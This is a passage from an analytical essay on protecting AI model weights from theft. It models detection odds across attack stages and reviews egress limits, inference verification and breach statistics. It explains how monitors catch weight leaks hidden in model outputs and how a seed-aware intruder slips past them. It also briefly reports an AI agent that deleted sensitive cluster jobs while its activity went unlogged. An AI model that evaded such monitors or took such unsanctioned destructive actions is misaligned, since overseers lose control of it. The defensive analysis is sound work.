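So Target had at least two days between the first alarms and the first loss of data, and its sensors had worked. Its finance chief, John Mulligan, testified that the company's security staff had received and evaluated signs of the intrusion, according to the Star Tribune's *Target missed multiple data breach warnings, Senate report says*. The committee's staff suggested that Target's team might have dismissed one alert as a false alarm if the system produced many. That was a guess, and a later list of missed opportunities always makes an intrusion look easier to stop than it was. The order of events still matters for the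 intruder's dilemma, because Target noticed signs of the intrusion more than once and still lost the data.

Ignored alerts weaken the defence at every stage. If staff act on only half of them, a 25% chance of detecting the intruder at each stage becomes a 12.5% chance of stopping the intruder there, and the intruder's chance of getting through all eight stages rises from 10% to 34%.

A delayed response, by contrast, makes alerts in the last stages useless. Suppose all eight stages take equally long and responders need as much time as four of them. An alert in the last four stages then comes too late, so the intruder only has to get through the first four undetected, which happens 0.75^4, or 32%, of the time. If the response takes as long as six stages, the intruder succeeds 56% of the time. If it takes as long as all eight, detection can't stop the intruder, however good the sensors are.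 Working faster helps the intruder exactly as much as a proportionally slower response does.

Bianco has since accepted a version of this point, arguing in *Why Assume AI Breach is the Next Evolution in Security* that the attacker's dilemma still favours defenders, but only those who can act at machine speed. An alert that arrives an hour late is useless if the intrusion takes minutes. Bianco recommends automated responses that managers authorise in advance, backed by internal barriers that limit how far an intruder can get before anyone reacts.

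People hesitate partly because fast responses can disrupt service. *Defender Policy Evaluation and Resource Allocation Using MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Data* (Outkin, Schulz and colleagues, 2021) presents a mathematical model of multi-step attacks in which the defender can always take back control of a system but may have to take it offline for a while. An AI company that cuts off its model servers on a false alarm interrupts its own customers. If it waits until it is certain, it gives up some of the stages on which its 10% depended.

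### Repeated campaigns

If a state mounts ten independent campaigns, each with a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. Joyce described the NSA's own approach as similarly persistent: "we'll poke and poke and wait and wait until we get in" (quoted in The Register, *NSA's top hacking boss explains how to protect your network*, 2016). He also said that zero-days were less common in state operations than people think, because persistence gets attackers into big corporate networks without them. Joyce was mostly talking about getting in, the part of an operation that the defender's dilemma describes best, but attackers can apply the same patience to the later stages.

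The defender can regain much of the lost advantage by improving detection at each stage. Raising the detection rate from 25% to 44% per stage cuts the attacker's chance of success from 10% to about 1% for one campaign, and the chance of at least one success in ten campaigns from 65% to 9%. This is the strongest arithmetical argument for the intruder's dilemma, because a moderate improvement at every stage greatly reduces the attacker's overall odds. If a campaign costs $10 million, RAND's upper figure for an OC4 operation, the expected cost per successful theft also rises, from $100 million at a 10% chance of success to $1 billion at 1%.

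Shared failures also raise the 65% risk from ten campaigns, and by how much depends on whether they last. The earlier example assumed a 30% chance that something defeats every sensor. If that is the chance of a permanent weakness in the company's design, the weakness is present for all ten campaigns or for none, and the overall risk is 76%. If each campaign brings a fresh 30% chance, say because the attacker has a new zero-day or has stolen another administrator's account, the overall risk is 99%.

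Outkin and colleagues object to judging a defence by its chance of failure over a fixed period, because real attacks have no known start or end. They propose measuring the share of time that an attacker spends "ready", meaning they have completed every preparatory step and can strike. This measure suits their example, an attack on a power grid, where an intruder may want to wait for the right moment and the defender can still remove them. It suits theft less well, because a thief needs to be ready only once to copy the weights.

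### What each side learns

The 65% figure is based on the same chance of success for all ten campaigns. Hutchins and colleagues expect each attempt to be less likely to succeed than the one before, because the defender has seen more of the attacker's methods. If the attacker's chances halve after every failure, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the chance that at least one of the ten campaigns succeeds is 19%.

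Defenders who identify an attacker's tool can also share what they know and block it elsewhere, which is why Bianco, in *How Agentic AI Reshapes Security Economics*, calls exposure irreversible. An attacker who is caught may therefore lose access, equipment and perhaps the use of the same tools against other targets.

None of this happens if the defender doesn't notice the intrusion. An intruder who explores a network and leaves undetected returns with better information. If that raises the chance of success by five percentage points each time, from 10% on the first campaign to 55% on the tenth, the chance that at least one campaign succeeds is 98%. The difference between 19% and 98% comes entirely from whether the defender or the attacker learns more between attempts.

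Supporters of the intruder's dilemma usually assume that the defender knows the network better than the intruder does. Zeltser argues in *Transform the Defender's Dilemma into the Defender's Advantage* that defenders can understand their own environment better than any attacker, and can channel intruders through a few well-guarded points. Joyce's account suggests that many don't. He told his audience that the NSA's hackers often knew a network better than the people who designed and ran it. He also said that when the agency's authorised testers returned to an organisation after two years, many of the flaws they had reported were still unrepaired. Joyce had an interest in impressing the audience, and Schneier wondered why the NSA had put him on stage. Even so, his claim about unrepaired flaws is consistent with what Schell's team had found decades earlier, that owners overestimate their own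 systems.

Throwing an intruder out may not end a campaign. In the model by Outkin and colleagues, a complete response sends the attacker back to the beginning, but a partial one, such as cleaning a single machine, sends them back only a step or two. An attacker who keeps a second foothold loses some time but learns which of their actions the defender can see. The defender also learns something, but may wrongly believe the danger is over.

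### One model, two sets of assumptions

The defender's dilemma and the intruder's dilemma look like rival theories, but a single formula covers both. Let *c* be the chance of a lasting common-cause failure, *d* the chance of detection at each of *k* stages, *L* the number of stages the intruder can complete while the defender responds, and *m* the number of campaigns. Leaving out learning, the chance that the weights are eventually lost is

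*c* + (1 − *c*) × [1 − (1 − (1 − *d*)^(*k* − *L*))^*m*].

When *c* and *L* are zero, an intruder who has one attempt (*m*) and must pass eight stages (*k*) has a 10% chance of success at a detection rate of 25%, as in the intruder's dilemma. If *c* and *L* stay at zero but the intruder has 20 attempts at a single stage, with a 95% chance of being stopped each time, the chance of success is 64%, the same as for the 20 routes in the defender's dilemma. People who cite the defender's dilemma are therefore assuming a short path and many tries, while those who cite the intruder's dilemma are assuming a long path, independent sensors, an immediate response and a single try.

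The table compares two imaginary companies, each with eight stages between an intruder and the weights. The last column shows how the stronger company would do if one thing at a time were as bad as it is at the weaker company.

| Quantity (illustrative values) | Stronger company | Weaker company | Risk at the stronger company if only this gets worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection at each stage | 40% | 10% | 86% |
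| Chance of a common-cause failure | 1% | 30% | 36% |
| Stages completed before the response takes effect | 1 | 4 | 35% |
| Campaigns the attacker mounts | 3 | 10 | 25% |
| Overall risk of losing the weights | 9% | More than 99% | |

Weak detection does the most damage here, mainly because detection has a wide range in the table. With other ranges, the order would change. Whatever the ranges, the stronger company needs all four conditions at once. Excellent sensors are little use if the company takes a week to act on what they detect, and a fast response team can't react to an intruder who has switched the sensors off.

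The company largely controls the first three rows and can test them with a red team, at least against the methods its testers know. The fourth is up to the attacker and depends on cost. A criminal gang that loses its tools and several months' work in each failed campaign may give up after one or two, while a state can pay for dozens.

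## How model weights differ from other secrets

Both dilemmas grew out of the defence of ordinary secrets, such as documents, passwords and payment card numbers. Model weights are harder to steal in some ways, because the file is far bigger than most secrets, few people need to read it, and the company decides how many places hold a copy. But the company also has to keep the weights running on many machines at once to serve its customers, and its researchers want quick access to them, which makes theft easier.

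### The size of the file

Current models can have trillions of parameters (another word for weights), according to *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration*. A trillion parameters stored at one byte each fill one terabyte.

The time needed to transfer the file out depends on the connection speed. One terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so at 1 gigabit per second the transfer takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. At 1 megabyte per second, which is 125 times slower, it takes a million seconds, or about 11.6 days. A one-megabyte document would take one second at the slower speed.

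Model weights are so large that a company may be able to protect them by restricting how much data leaves its network, as Ryan Greenblatt proposes in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*. This approach can't protect a dissident's emails, a program's source code or research know-how, because they take up far less space.

The size of a weight file also means that a theft can fail even after much of the file has been copied. A thief who gets a tenth of an email archive can read those emails, but a tenth of a weight file is of little use because the model needs nearly all of its numbers to work. The defender therefore benefits from interrupting the copying at any point before the end, but a thief who finishes has the whole model.

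### What an egress limit buys

An egress limit caps how much data can leave a protected network in a given time. It slows exfiltration, the final stage, which gives defenders more time to detect the theft.

Suppose a company has a 20% chance per day of noticing a large unauthorised transfer. (The probabilities in this section are illustrative.) A transfer that takes 2.2 hours has a 98% chance of escaping notice, while one that takes 11.6 days has an 8% chance. If responders need two days to cut the thief off, they cannot stop the 2.2-hour transfer. They have an 88% chance of stopping the 11.6-day transfer before it finishes, since they must notice it within the first 9.6 days.

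The delay helps a company much less if it rarely checks for suspicious transfers. If the chance of noticing is 1% per day, the 11.6-day transfer still goes unnoticed 89% of the time.

In a May 2025 report on its security measures, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, called its own limits preliminary and experimental. It expected to lower them over time until stealing the weights before anyone noticed would be very difficult, even for an attacker who had otherwise badly compromised its systems. Setting the limits had already helped by forcing the company to find out what data was leaving its systems and why.

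A limit on network transfers does not stop a thief from carrying the weights out on a pocket-sized drive, which can hold a terabyte. The company also needs an approved way to send complete copies quickly to new data centres and cloud partners, and anyone who can misuse that approval avoids the delay. Compressing the weights shortens the transfer time too, so a limit based on the full file size gives less protection than expected.

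The harder problem is that the company must also serve its customers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) says that providers must often let hundreds of gigabytes a day in and out of their data centres. A limit of 1 megabyte per second allows only about 86 gigabytes a day, so it could suit a storage system or a research cluster but would be too low for a large public service.

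*Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* explains that an upload cap could in principle protect even the servers that answer customers, including when an attacker controls them completely. This works only if the answers don't add up to much more data than the weights. In the discussion under the paper, one commenter defending the proposal called this a core assumption and thought it reasonably likely to hold for a laboratory's most capable model. Another estimated that a slow leak that would take more than 40 years at 10 million user sessions a month would take about five months at a billion. The protection therefore weakens as a model becomes popular, because traffic grows with the number of customers while the weights stay the same size.

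### More copies and more hands

To sell a model's answers, a company has to load the weights onto many accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models, often in data centres it doesn't own. According to Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, the company's best model at the time, ran on the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as on Anthropic's own service. Versions of Claude for national security work ran on two further Amazon clouds, built for secret and top-secret material.

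Each additional place the weights are stored gives attackers another route, as in the defender's dilemma. If a model's weights are stored in four places, each with a 1% chance of theft per year, the overall risk is about 4% per year. If one place has a 10% chance instead, the overall risk rises to about 13%, and most of it comes from that place.

Anthropic requires its partners to have security controls equivalent to its own, so the gap between the best and the worst security may be smaller than this. But the company expects the problem to grow. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the second edition of the Risk Report, relays the report's warning that new computing capacity is coming from providers whose security is unevenly developed.

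A company that runs its own data centres can depend less on cloud providers, but it has to supply the guards and locks itself. In October 2026, Anthropic added physical security of data centres to the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of planned safety work. It also added platform security, because it was building more of its own data centres and running more servers without a cloud provider's usual layer of software.

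The number of people who can read the weights is easier to reduce than the number of machines that can, because most employees who use a model need only its answers. Anthropic's policy page still includes proposals from October 2024 for research tools that work without direct access to the weights, and for temporary permission for the few people who need direct access (Anthropic, 2026).

Researchers who study or retrain the model are harder to accommodate, because they work on the weights directly and every restriction slows them down. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, Thiergart (2025) said that some laboratories' weights were still stored on researchers' own machines and laptops, though she expected this to become rarer. She also thought that the extreme compartmentalisation typical of secret government programmes would reduce AI companies' productivity too much.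 An egress limit around the data centre does not protect a copy on a laptop outside it, so a single exception for a hurried researcher can remove most of the protection that the weights' size provides.

### Controls on the way to the weights

Software allowlisting is one of several controls that act before a thief has anything to copy. It is meant to keep an attacker from gaining a first foothold. Employees' computers can run only programs the company has approved, so a malicious program won't start, however it arrived. In 2025 Anthropic claimed only that allowlisting, together with its monitoring software, blocks "less sophisticated malware". Allowlisting can't stop an attacker from misusing an approved program.

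Network segmentation guards against lateral movement by dividing the network into zones and blocking most traffic between them, so an intruder on an office laptop can't connect directly to the machines that hold the weights. Engineers can accidentally remove these divisions when they change the software, so Anthropic runs automatic tests to check that machines that aren't supposed to exchange traffic can't.

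Two-party approval controls access to the weights themselves. To get access, which is temporary, an employee at Anthropic has to log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. An intruder who has taken over one employee's account therefore still needs someone else's approval.

How much a second approval helps depends on how the approver is chosen. In Nevo's example, 50 employees each had a 2% chance of leaking the weights, so the company had a 64% chance of losing them. Suppose a dishonest employee now needs a second dishonest employee to approve the request, and each dishonest employee tries once. If the system chooses the approver at random, the risk falls to about 2%. If dishonest employees can find each other and choose their own approver, the company loses the weights whenever at least two employees are dishonest, which has a 26% chance of happening.

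Honest approvers can also be careless. If they approve half of all dishonest requests, the risk is about 39% even with random selection. Anthropic's employees, for example, often have to approve commands before its coding agent can run them, and the February report says this review seems weak against even simple attempts to make a command look relevant. The company thinks this is probably because almost every command is harmless, so people stop paying attention. Requests to read the weights should be rarer, which ought to keep approvers more alert, provided that the company keeps them rare.

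Anthropic's 2024 plans also included fake model weights as decoys. Decoys suit weights particularly well because an egress limit makes a thief spend days copying a worthless file after triggering an alarm.

### Encryption while the model runs

Ordinary encryption protects a file on a disk or on its way across a network. But a chip has to decrypt a model's weights to run it, and anyone who controls the server may then be able to read them. When a model is serving customers, its weights are exposed in this way nearly all the time.

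Confidential computing is meant to close the gap. The weights stay encrypted in the computer's main memory, and the chip decrypts them only inside a protected area that neither the computer's administrators nor the rest of the machine, including the operating system, can read. In a check called attestation, the chip sends a separate key service a signed statement of which software it is running, and the service releases the decryption key only if the statement matches an approved version.

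The control guards the weights once an intruder has reached the server that holds them. It is most useful in a rented data centre, because the AI company no longer has to trust every administrator the cloud provider employs. RAND recommends it for protecting weights in use.

Confidential computing reduces how many things the company has to trust, but it still has to trust the chip's maker, the key service and the approved software. This is an improvement only if those few are very trustworthy. If the approved software has a flaw that leaks the weights, the chip will still decrypt them for it. A flaw in the chip's design would be worse, since it could expose every copy running on that type of chip at once, in any cloud.

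### Checking what the model sends out

An intruder who controls a server that answers customers could hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers. Segmentation and simple egress limits don't handle this well, because the answers are supposed to leave the network. Inference verification checks that an answer came from the expected weights, run in the expected way.

The check relies on the fact that a language model's output can be reproduced. At each step, the model calculates the probability of every possible next token, and software picks one using a random number from a generator with a known starting value, called the seed. Someone with the same weights, prompt and seed can therefore repeat the calculation and find out which token the software should have picked. A separate, trusted server does this and compares the result with what was sent. Checking an answer costs less than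 producing it because the server already has the whole text and can process it in one pass, typically three to ten times as fast.

The comparison is never exact because different chips and software round numbers slightly differently, so even an honest server sometimes picks another token. Rinberg and colleagues measured the size of these differences and scored each token by how likely an honest server was to produce it. Unlikely tokens appear more often as an intruder hides more data in the answers.

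The method was tested on four openly available models with 3 to 30 billion parameters. On the largest, it cut the information that an intruder could smuggle out to less than 0.5% of the traffic. For a one-terabyte model that sends out 1,000 gigabytes a day, this would lengthen a theft from about one day to more than 200. An intruder who tries to go faster risks detection, and the model may be outdated by the time a slower theft finishes, though it can still be dangerous.

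The false-positive rate is less clear, because the paper gives it as below 1% in its summary and as 0.01% in its list of results. A rate of 1% would produce 10,000 false alarms per million items checked, while 0.01% would produce 100.

Continuous checking makes false alarms harder to control, because the company repeats the test after every answer and each repetition is another chance for error. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (October 2026) describes a statistical method that adds up evidence from one answer to the next while keeping the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a chosen level, however long the system runs. In tests on four models, the method quickly caught every simulated leak in which the intruder didn't know the seed. When the intruder did know it, some very slow leaks went unnoticed for at least 250 answers. Leaking that slowly could considerably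 delay the theft of a large weight file, but it would be fast enough to steal a small secret.

The checking server needs the weights to repeat the calculation, so it is one more place they could be stolen from. Rinberg and colleagues propose running it on isolated hardware and software, which is practical because it doesn't have to serve customers quickly.

Anthropic has built a prototype that runs on production traffic and checks that the outputs come from a specific set of weights, according to its October 2026 roadmap update. While developing it, the company began to digitally sign all its internal token traffic. A signature lets a receiving system confirm that nobody has altered the text since it was signed, but not that the text was legitimate to begin with. The signatures have revealed one fault so far, which Anthropic describes as extremely rare and benign. This is encouraging evidence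 that the system detects small irregularities in real use. The update gives no figures for how well the prototype would detect a deliberate leak.

### Ten controls and what they share

Anthropic's February report lists ten notable controls for protecting weights, and the commentary on the August edition names the same ten. Anthropic designed them mainly to protect against criminals and corporate spies rather than states. The table's last column is an inference from how such controls usually work, since Anthropic doesn't disclose who administers each one.

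| Control | What it guards | What it probably depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Egress limits | Exfiltration over the network | Network and cloud settings |
| Two-party approval | Access to the weights | Login system, plus an attentive approver |
| Software allowlisting | First foothold on an employee's device | Device management |
| Hardware security keys | Logins with stolen passwords | Login system |
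| Device authorisation | Logins from unapproved machines | Login system, device management |
| Cloud storage restrictions | Copying weights to outside storage | Network and cloud settings |
| Hourly re-authentication for privileged accounts | Continued use of a stolen login | Login system |
| Network segmentation | Lateral movement | Network and cloud settings |
| Centralised monitoring | Every stage | The logs and the people who read them |
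| Rules on where privileged requests may come from | Use of stolen credentials from outside | Network and cloud settings |

On this reading, the ten controls depend on about four things: the login system, device management, the network and cloud settings, and the monitoring. If each control independently had a 25% chance of stopping an intruder, the intruder would get past all ten about 6% of the time. If controls that depend on the same thing always failed together, the figure would be 32%. The true figure is probably in between. For example, a stolen password defeats none of the other login controls, but an administrator who can rewrite the permissions might defeat all four of them.

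Monitoring is supposed to catch what other controls miss, but it can't if the same change disables both. Anthropic had such a failure in a different part of its business. From May 2025 to April 2026, a single setting disabled the filters against biological misuse on traffic from the contractors who rate its models' answers. According to the commentary on the August report, the setting also disabled the record of what the filters would have flagged, and nobody noticed for eleven months.

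In another incident in the same report, an AI agent deleted many computing jobs on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic was not logging the agent's activity and found out only because the jobs were gone. Copying a weight file leaves the original in place, so a theft would not be discovered this way.

Exceptions to controls matter as much as shared foundations. In 2025, Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its remaining tasks. The February list marks a redaction on one control, two-party approval. In the August edition, Anthropic withheld caveats on six of the ten controls without saying which six. Withholding them may be sensible, since a public list of weak points would help thieves, but it prevents outsiders from judging how many of the ten apply everywhere.

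Controls are most likely to fail independently when they run on separate equipment managed by different people. An egress limit built into dedicated hardware would keep working after an intruder had stolen an administrator's login, and would slow the theft of the weights even if nobody noticed it. Inference verification on an isolated server would also keep working after the login was stolen, and confidential computing would keep working even if a cloud administrator were dishonest. These controls also complement one another, because confidential computing makes the weights hard to read on the server, the egress limit slows bulk copying, and verification restricts what an intruder can hide in the traffic that the limit has to allow.

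All three are still useless against someone with permission to move a complete, readable copy. That person's main obstacles are the approval process and the building's physical security, and the file's size is a minor inconvenience.

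## What breach statistics show about detection

No AI company has published how often it would notice an intruder at each stage of a theft. The nearest measurements come from people who investigate break-ins at other organisations and record how long the intruders stayed and who noticed them. Google's incident-response business Mandiant and the American telecoms company Verizon publish the best-known annual collections of these records.

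### Two weeks for most intruders, four months for spies

Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) covers more than 500,000 hours that the company's consultants spent investigating targeted attacks in 2025. The median dwell time, which is how long an intruder is inside before someone finds out, was 14 days, up from 11 in 2024.

Intruders stayed much longer in espionage cases, with a median of 122 days. The median was the same for North Korean IT workers, who become insiders by getting remote jobs under false identities. Cases involving BRICKSTORM, a program that gives intruders a hidden way back in, averaged 393 days. That figure isn't directly comparable with the medians because a few very long intrusions can pull up an average.

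Victims found the first evidence themselves in 52% of all cases, up from 43% a year earlier. An outsider told them in 34%, and the attacker did in 14%. In ransomware cases, where criminals lock up or steal data and demand payment, victims learned of the intrusion from the attacker 44% of the time, found it themselves 41% of the time and heard from an outsider 15% of the time.

If attackers announced themselves only in ransomware cases, these percentages imply that ransomware made up roughly 32% of the total. On that estimate, victims found about 57% of the remaining intrusions themselves and learned of the other 43% from outsiders, as Target did from the Department of Justice. The intruder's dilemma depends on the defender noticing the intrusion, but even among intrusions that somebody eventually discovered, the defender was often not the first to notice.

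### Why the fall since 2015 flatters defenders

Mandiant's median dwell time fell from 146 days in 2015 to 10 days in 2023, according to Fixed Intel. *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (2019) cites a 2015 edition of Mandiant's report that gave a median of 205 days. Even after the recent rise to 14 days, the median is about 90% lower than in 2015.

Some of this decline is real progress, but ransomware would have lowered the median even if defenders had learned nothing, because criminals who want a ransom have to tell the victim, usually soon, while spies try to stay hidden. Suppose an investigator handles 100 espionage cases in one year, with a median of 146 days from intrusion to detection. The next year brings 100 similar espionage cases, plus 150 ransomware cases in which the ransom note appears within ten days. The median for all 250 cases drops to ten days or less,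 even though the median for espionage is still 146 days.

Dwell time also falls when attackers finish sooner. Some criminal groups specialise in breaking in and then hand over their access to a second group. Mandiant reports that the median time from entry to hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. An intrusion has a short dwell time whether the criminals did their damage quickly or a security team stopped them early.

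The espionage median of 122 days in 2025 is not far below the overall median of 146 days in 2015. The two aren't directly comparable, because the older figure covers every kind of intruder. But defenders probably haven't gained as much against spies as the drop in the overall median from 146 to 14 days suggests.

The recent rise in the median needs the same caution. Espionage groups made up 16% of the groups Mandiant observed in 2025, up from 8%, while the share of financially motivated groups fell from 55% to 41%. More espionage cases would raise the median even if detection had stayed the same. Better detection could also raise it, because finding an intruder who has been hiding for a year adds a very long case to the statistics.

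### How intruders get in, and how many are spies

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* has a much larger sample, with more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries between November 2024 and October 2025. Almost a hundred contributors supplied the records, including forensic firms, police forces and insurers. An incident counts as a breach only if someone without authorisation definitely obtained data.

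Intruders exploited a software flaw to get in in 31% of breaches, excluding those caused by mistakes or by misuse of legitimate access, up from 20% a year earlier. Phishing accounted for 16% and stolen logins for 13%, although stolen logins played a part at some point in 39% of breaches. Mandiant's figure for software flaws is almost the same, at 32%.

Defenders are slow to close these routes. Organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws they had from a US government list of flaws known to be under attack, and the median time to a full fix was 43 days. Verizon found that 60% to 70% of instances were still open after a week, regardless of the year or how mature the organisation was. Even instant patching would have come too late for some flaws. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) puts the mean time to exploitation at minus seven days, meaning that attackers on average start using a flaw about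 a week before a patch exists. These figures support the part of the defender's dilemma that concerns getting in.

State-affiliated attackers appeared in close to 15% of the breaches Verizon analyzed. Within "System Intrusion", its category for more complex break-ins, espionage was a motive in 12%. The share ranges from 21% in education and 15% in manufacturing to 3% in finance and 2% in healthcare, according to Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026).

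The share of breaches motivated by espionage also varies implausibly from year to year. In manufacturing, it rose from 3% in the 2024 edition of Verizon's report to 20% in the 2025 edition, as ASIS International reported, before falling to 15% in 2026. A change in the records supplied to Verizon is at least as likely an explanation for the jump as a sudden increase in spying on manufacturers. Verizon acknowledges that its contributors change, and says it now collects more data in bulk from large public extortion and espionage campaigns. The 15% figure is therefore a poor guide to how much of the world's hacking is espionage. It is a worse guide to the risk for an AI company, which has model weights that few manufacturers or hospitals have.

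The 2025 edition reported separately on how espionage breaches began. According to DomainTools, about 70% started with an exploited flaw, compared with 20% of all breaches. This is consistent with Joyce's remark that states use zero-days less than people think, because many exploited flaws are old ones that the victim never patched.

### What official records add

Both collections start from organisations where something went wrong, whereas the British government surveys a representative sample of businesses and charities. The *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), commissioned by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and the Home Office, is based on interviews held between August and December 2025. Some 43% of businesses had identified a breach or attack in the previous 12 months, and 19% had been the victim of a cyber crime.

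Defenders look far more successful in this survey. Of the businesses that identified a breach or attack, only 19% reported any bad outcome, and the median cost of the most disruptive incident was £0. About half experienced only phishing. Ransomware affected 1% of businesses, whereas 48% of the breaches Verizon recorded involved it. The figures are compatible because the survey counts phishing emails that deceived no one, while Verizon's breach figures include only cases in which data was lost.

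The survey can't count breaches or attacks that businesses didn't notice, and DSIT says there are likely to be some. Only 30% of businesses monitor what their users do. Breaches or attacks were reported by 69% of large businesses and 42% of the smallest ones, and part of the gap may exist because large businesses have more people looking for them.

American states require companies to report breaches, but the notices are too incomplete to confirm or refute Mandiant's trend in dwell times. *Statistical Modeling of Data Breach Risks* (2022) analysed 2,123 notices to California's attorney general from 2012 to 2020 and could not calculate the time to discovery for 36.65% of them. *On the evolution of data breach reporting patterns and frequency* (2023) compared several states and found that only Maine had three years of breaches with discovery dates, so it studied the whole delay from breach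 to report instead. It also excluded breaches from before reporting became compulsory, because the increase in reporting would have looked like an increase in breaches.

### The intrusions nobody counts

Tony Martin-Vegue, a risk specialist, explains in an appendix to Verizon's report that a breach enters a dataset only if the attack succeeded, somebody noticed it, and the record reached a contributor and met the quality criteria. The 48% for ransomware is a share of these recorded breaches, so it doesn't mean that an organisation has a 48% chance of an attack.

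Breach statistics can miss long intrusions or understate their length. Verizon's latest data, published in May 2026, covers incidents up to the end of October 2025. If a spy broke in that October and went unnoticed for 393 days, the victim would find out around November 2026, too late for that edition. Mandiant notes that organisations commonly keep activity logs for 90 days and that some intruders delete them. Investigators who have to date an intrusion from the oldest surviving evidence may therefore underestimate how long it lasted.

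Mandiant's clients are not a random sample either. A company that catches an intruder within an hour and removes them has little reason to hire outside investigators, so the caseload probably contains too few quick detections, which makes typical dwell times look too long. The caseload also omits undiscovered intrusions, which makes dwell times look too short. Nobody knows which effect is larger overall, but the second probably matters more for espionage, where the aim is to avoid discovery.

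Criminals also distort the record. Verizon compared the victims that ransomware gangs named in public with payments to the gangs' known accounts. For the median gang, only about 9% of the named victims had paid. That was fewer than expected, which suggests that gangs may have made up a significant share of their victims.

To see how much the filters matter, suppose 1,000 intruders get into a group of companies. The defenders catch and stop 600 of them. The other 400 steal data, and the victims only ever learn about 100 of those thefts.

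| What the dataset contains | Intrusions recorded | Share that ended in theft |
|---|---|---|
| Known breaches only | 100 | 100% |
| Every intrusion the defenders know about | 700 | 14% |
| Every intrusion that happened | 1,000 | 40% |

The first row alone suggests that attackers always win, while the second makes defenders look dominant. Stealthier thieves would make the defenders look even better. If victims learned about only 50 of the 400 thefts, the share of known intrusions that ended in theft would fall from 14% to 8%, even though the number of successful thefts was the same.

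Dwell times can mislead in the same way. If only 100 of 400 thieves were ever caught, the median dwell time for those 100 might be 14 days. The full group of 400 would have no median, because most of them were never discovered.

### From dwell time to the chance of detection

With those reservations, a median dwell time can give a rough estimate of the chance of detection in the staged formula. If the chance of detection is the same every day, a median of 14 days corresponds to about 4.8% a day, and a median of 122 days to about 0.57%.

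Suppose an operation has eight stages of ten days each. At the first rate, the defender has a 39% chance of noticing the intruder in each stage, and the intruder gets through all eight unnoticed about 2% of the time. At the espionage rate, the chance of detection per stage is only 5.5%, and the intruder gets through 63% of the time. The two imaginary companies in the discussion of the intruder's dilemma had detection rates of 40% and 10% per stage, so a typical victim of espionage seems to detect intruders less often than even the weaker company. The true detection rate is lower than 5.5%, because the medians exclude spies who were never found.

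This calculation is crude because a spy is unlikely to be equally visible every day, and because the 122 days come from organisations of all kinds, few of which would have guarded any one file as closely as an AI company can guard its weights. But the gap between 39% and 5.5% is large enough that even considerable error would not close it. An argument that states can't stay hidden should rest on the espionage figure rather than the overall median of 14 days.

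Breach statistics are less informative about the rest of the formula. When a spy stays for months, defenders have plenty of time to respond once someone raises the alarm, so slow response is probably a smaller problem in espionage than weak detection. The opposite may be true for criminals who hand over access within seconds. Kutscher describes espionage groups that deliberately establish themselves on network equipment that standard monitoring software can't cover. This suggests that shared blind spots are a problem, but it doesn't show how common they are. We also can't tell from a dataset of breaches how many campaigns a state mounts, because the failed ones are missing.

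### Enough time to move a weight file

At an egress limit of 1 megabyte per second, sending out a terabyte of weights would take 11.6 days, less than the overall median dwell time of 14 days. In 122 days, an intruder could send out about 10.5 terabytes under the same limit. A spy who spent nine-tenths of that time finding a way to the weights would still have 12.2 days left, just enough to send out one terabyte.

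A thief may take the data long before anyone discovers the intrusion, so dwell time doesn't measure how long the theft takes. *When to Invest in Security* (2017) looked at Verizon figures suggesting that very little time passed between the first compromise and the first loss of data, though the paper then examined the underlying public records for a more realistic picture. Verizon's figures probably exaggerate a weight thief's speed, because reaching well-guarded weights should take longer than grabbing the first confidential file.

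At the espionage rate of 0.57% a day, an 11.6-day transfer would go unnoticed about 94% of the time. The illustration of egress limits used a 20% daily chance of noticing the transfer, which is about 35 times higher. That could be realistic, because a terabyte leaving a network that normally sends out little is much easier to spot than a spy reading emails, but the company needs monitoring designed to detect it. If its responders need two days to cut off the thief, a 50% chance of stopping the transfer requires about a 7% chance of noticing it each day, roughly 12 times the espionage rate.

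## What state espionage cases show

Four espionage operations against American targets have good enough records to compare what exposed each spy and how much the spy had taken by then, which dwell-time averages don't show.

*Cybersecurity* (2022), from Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes how Russia's foreign intelligence service broke into SolarWinds as early as January 2019. Many federal agencies used the company's software to manage their networks, and the operation gave Russia access to nine of them, according to the House Oversight Committee's *Chairwoman Maloney Issues Statement on GAO Audit of Federal Agency Response* (2022). The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) covers a Chinese group's theft of American officials' email from Microsoft's cloud. It also briefly discusses a Russian intrusion into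 Microsoft's own corporate email, which the company disclosed in January 2024.

In a fourth operation, Chinese hackers known as Salt Typhoon got into American telephone networks. The Board, a panel that reviewed major incidents for the US government, was examining the operation when the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the panel's members in January 2025. Most public information about Salt Typhoon comes from officials' statements and agency advisories, so the details are less certain.

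| Operation | Time before discovery | What gave it away | What the intruders got |
|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds (Russia, found December 2020) | About 23 months | An unfamiliar phone on one employee's account at a security company | Access to nine federal agencies, and the security company's own testing tools |
| Officials' email in Microsoft's cloud (China, found June 2023) | A month from the first known access, perhaps longer | An alert at the State Department | About 60,000 State Department emails, and mail from 21 other organisations |
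| Microsoft's corporate email (Russia, found January 2024) | About seven weeks | Microsoft's own security team | Sensitive corporate email, then some source code |
| Salt Typhoon (China, found 2024) | Probably years | Signs of the same intruders on federal networks | Call records, and some officials' calls and messages |

In each case somebody eventually noticed the intruders, as the intruder's dilemma predicts. But by then the intruders had obtained much of what they came for.

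### One alert among 22 victims

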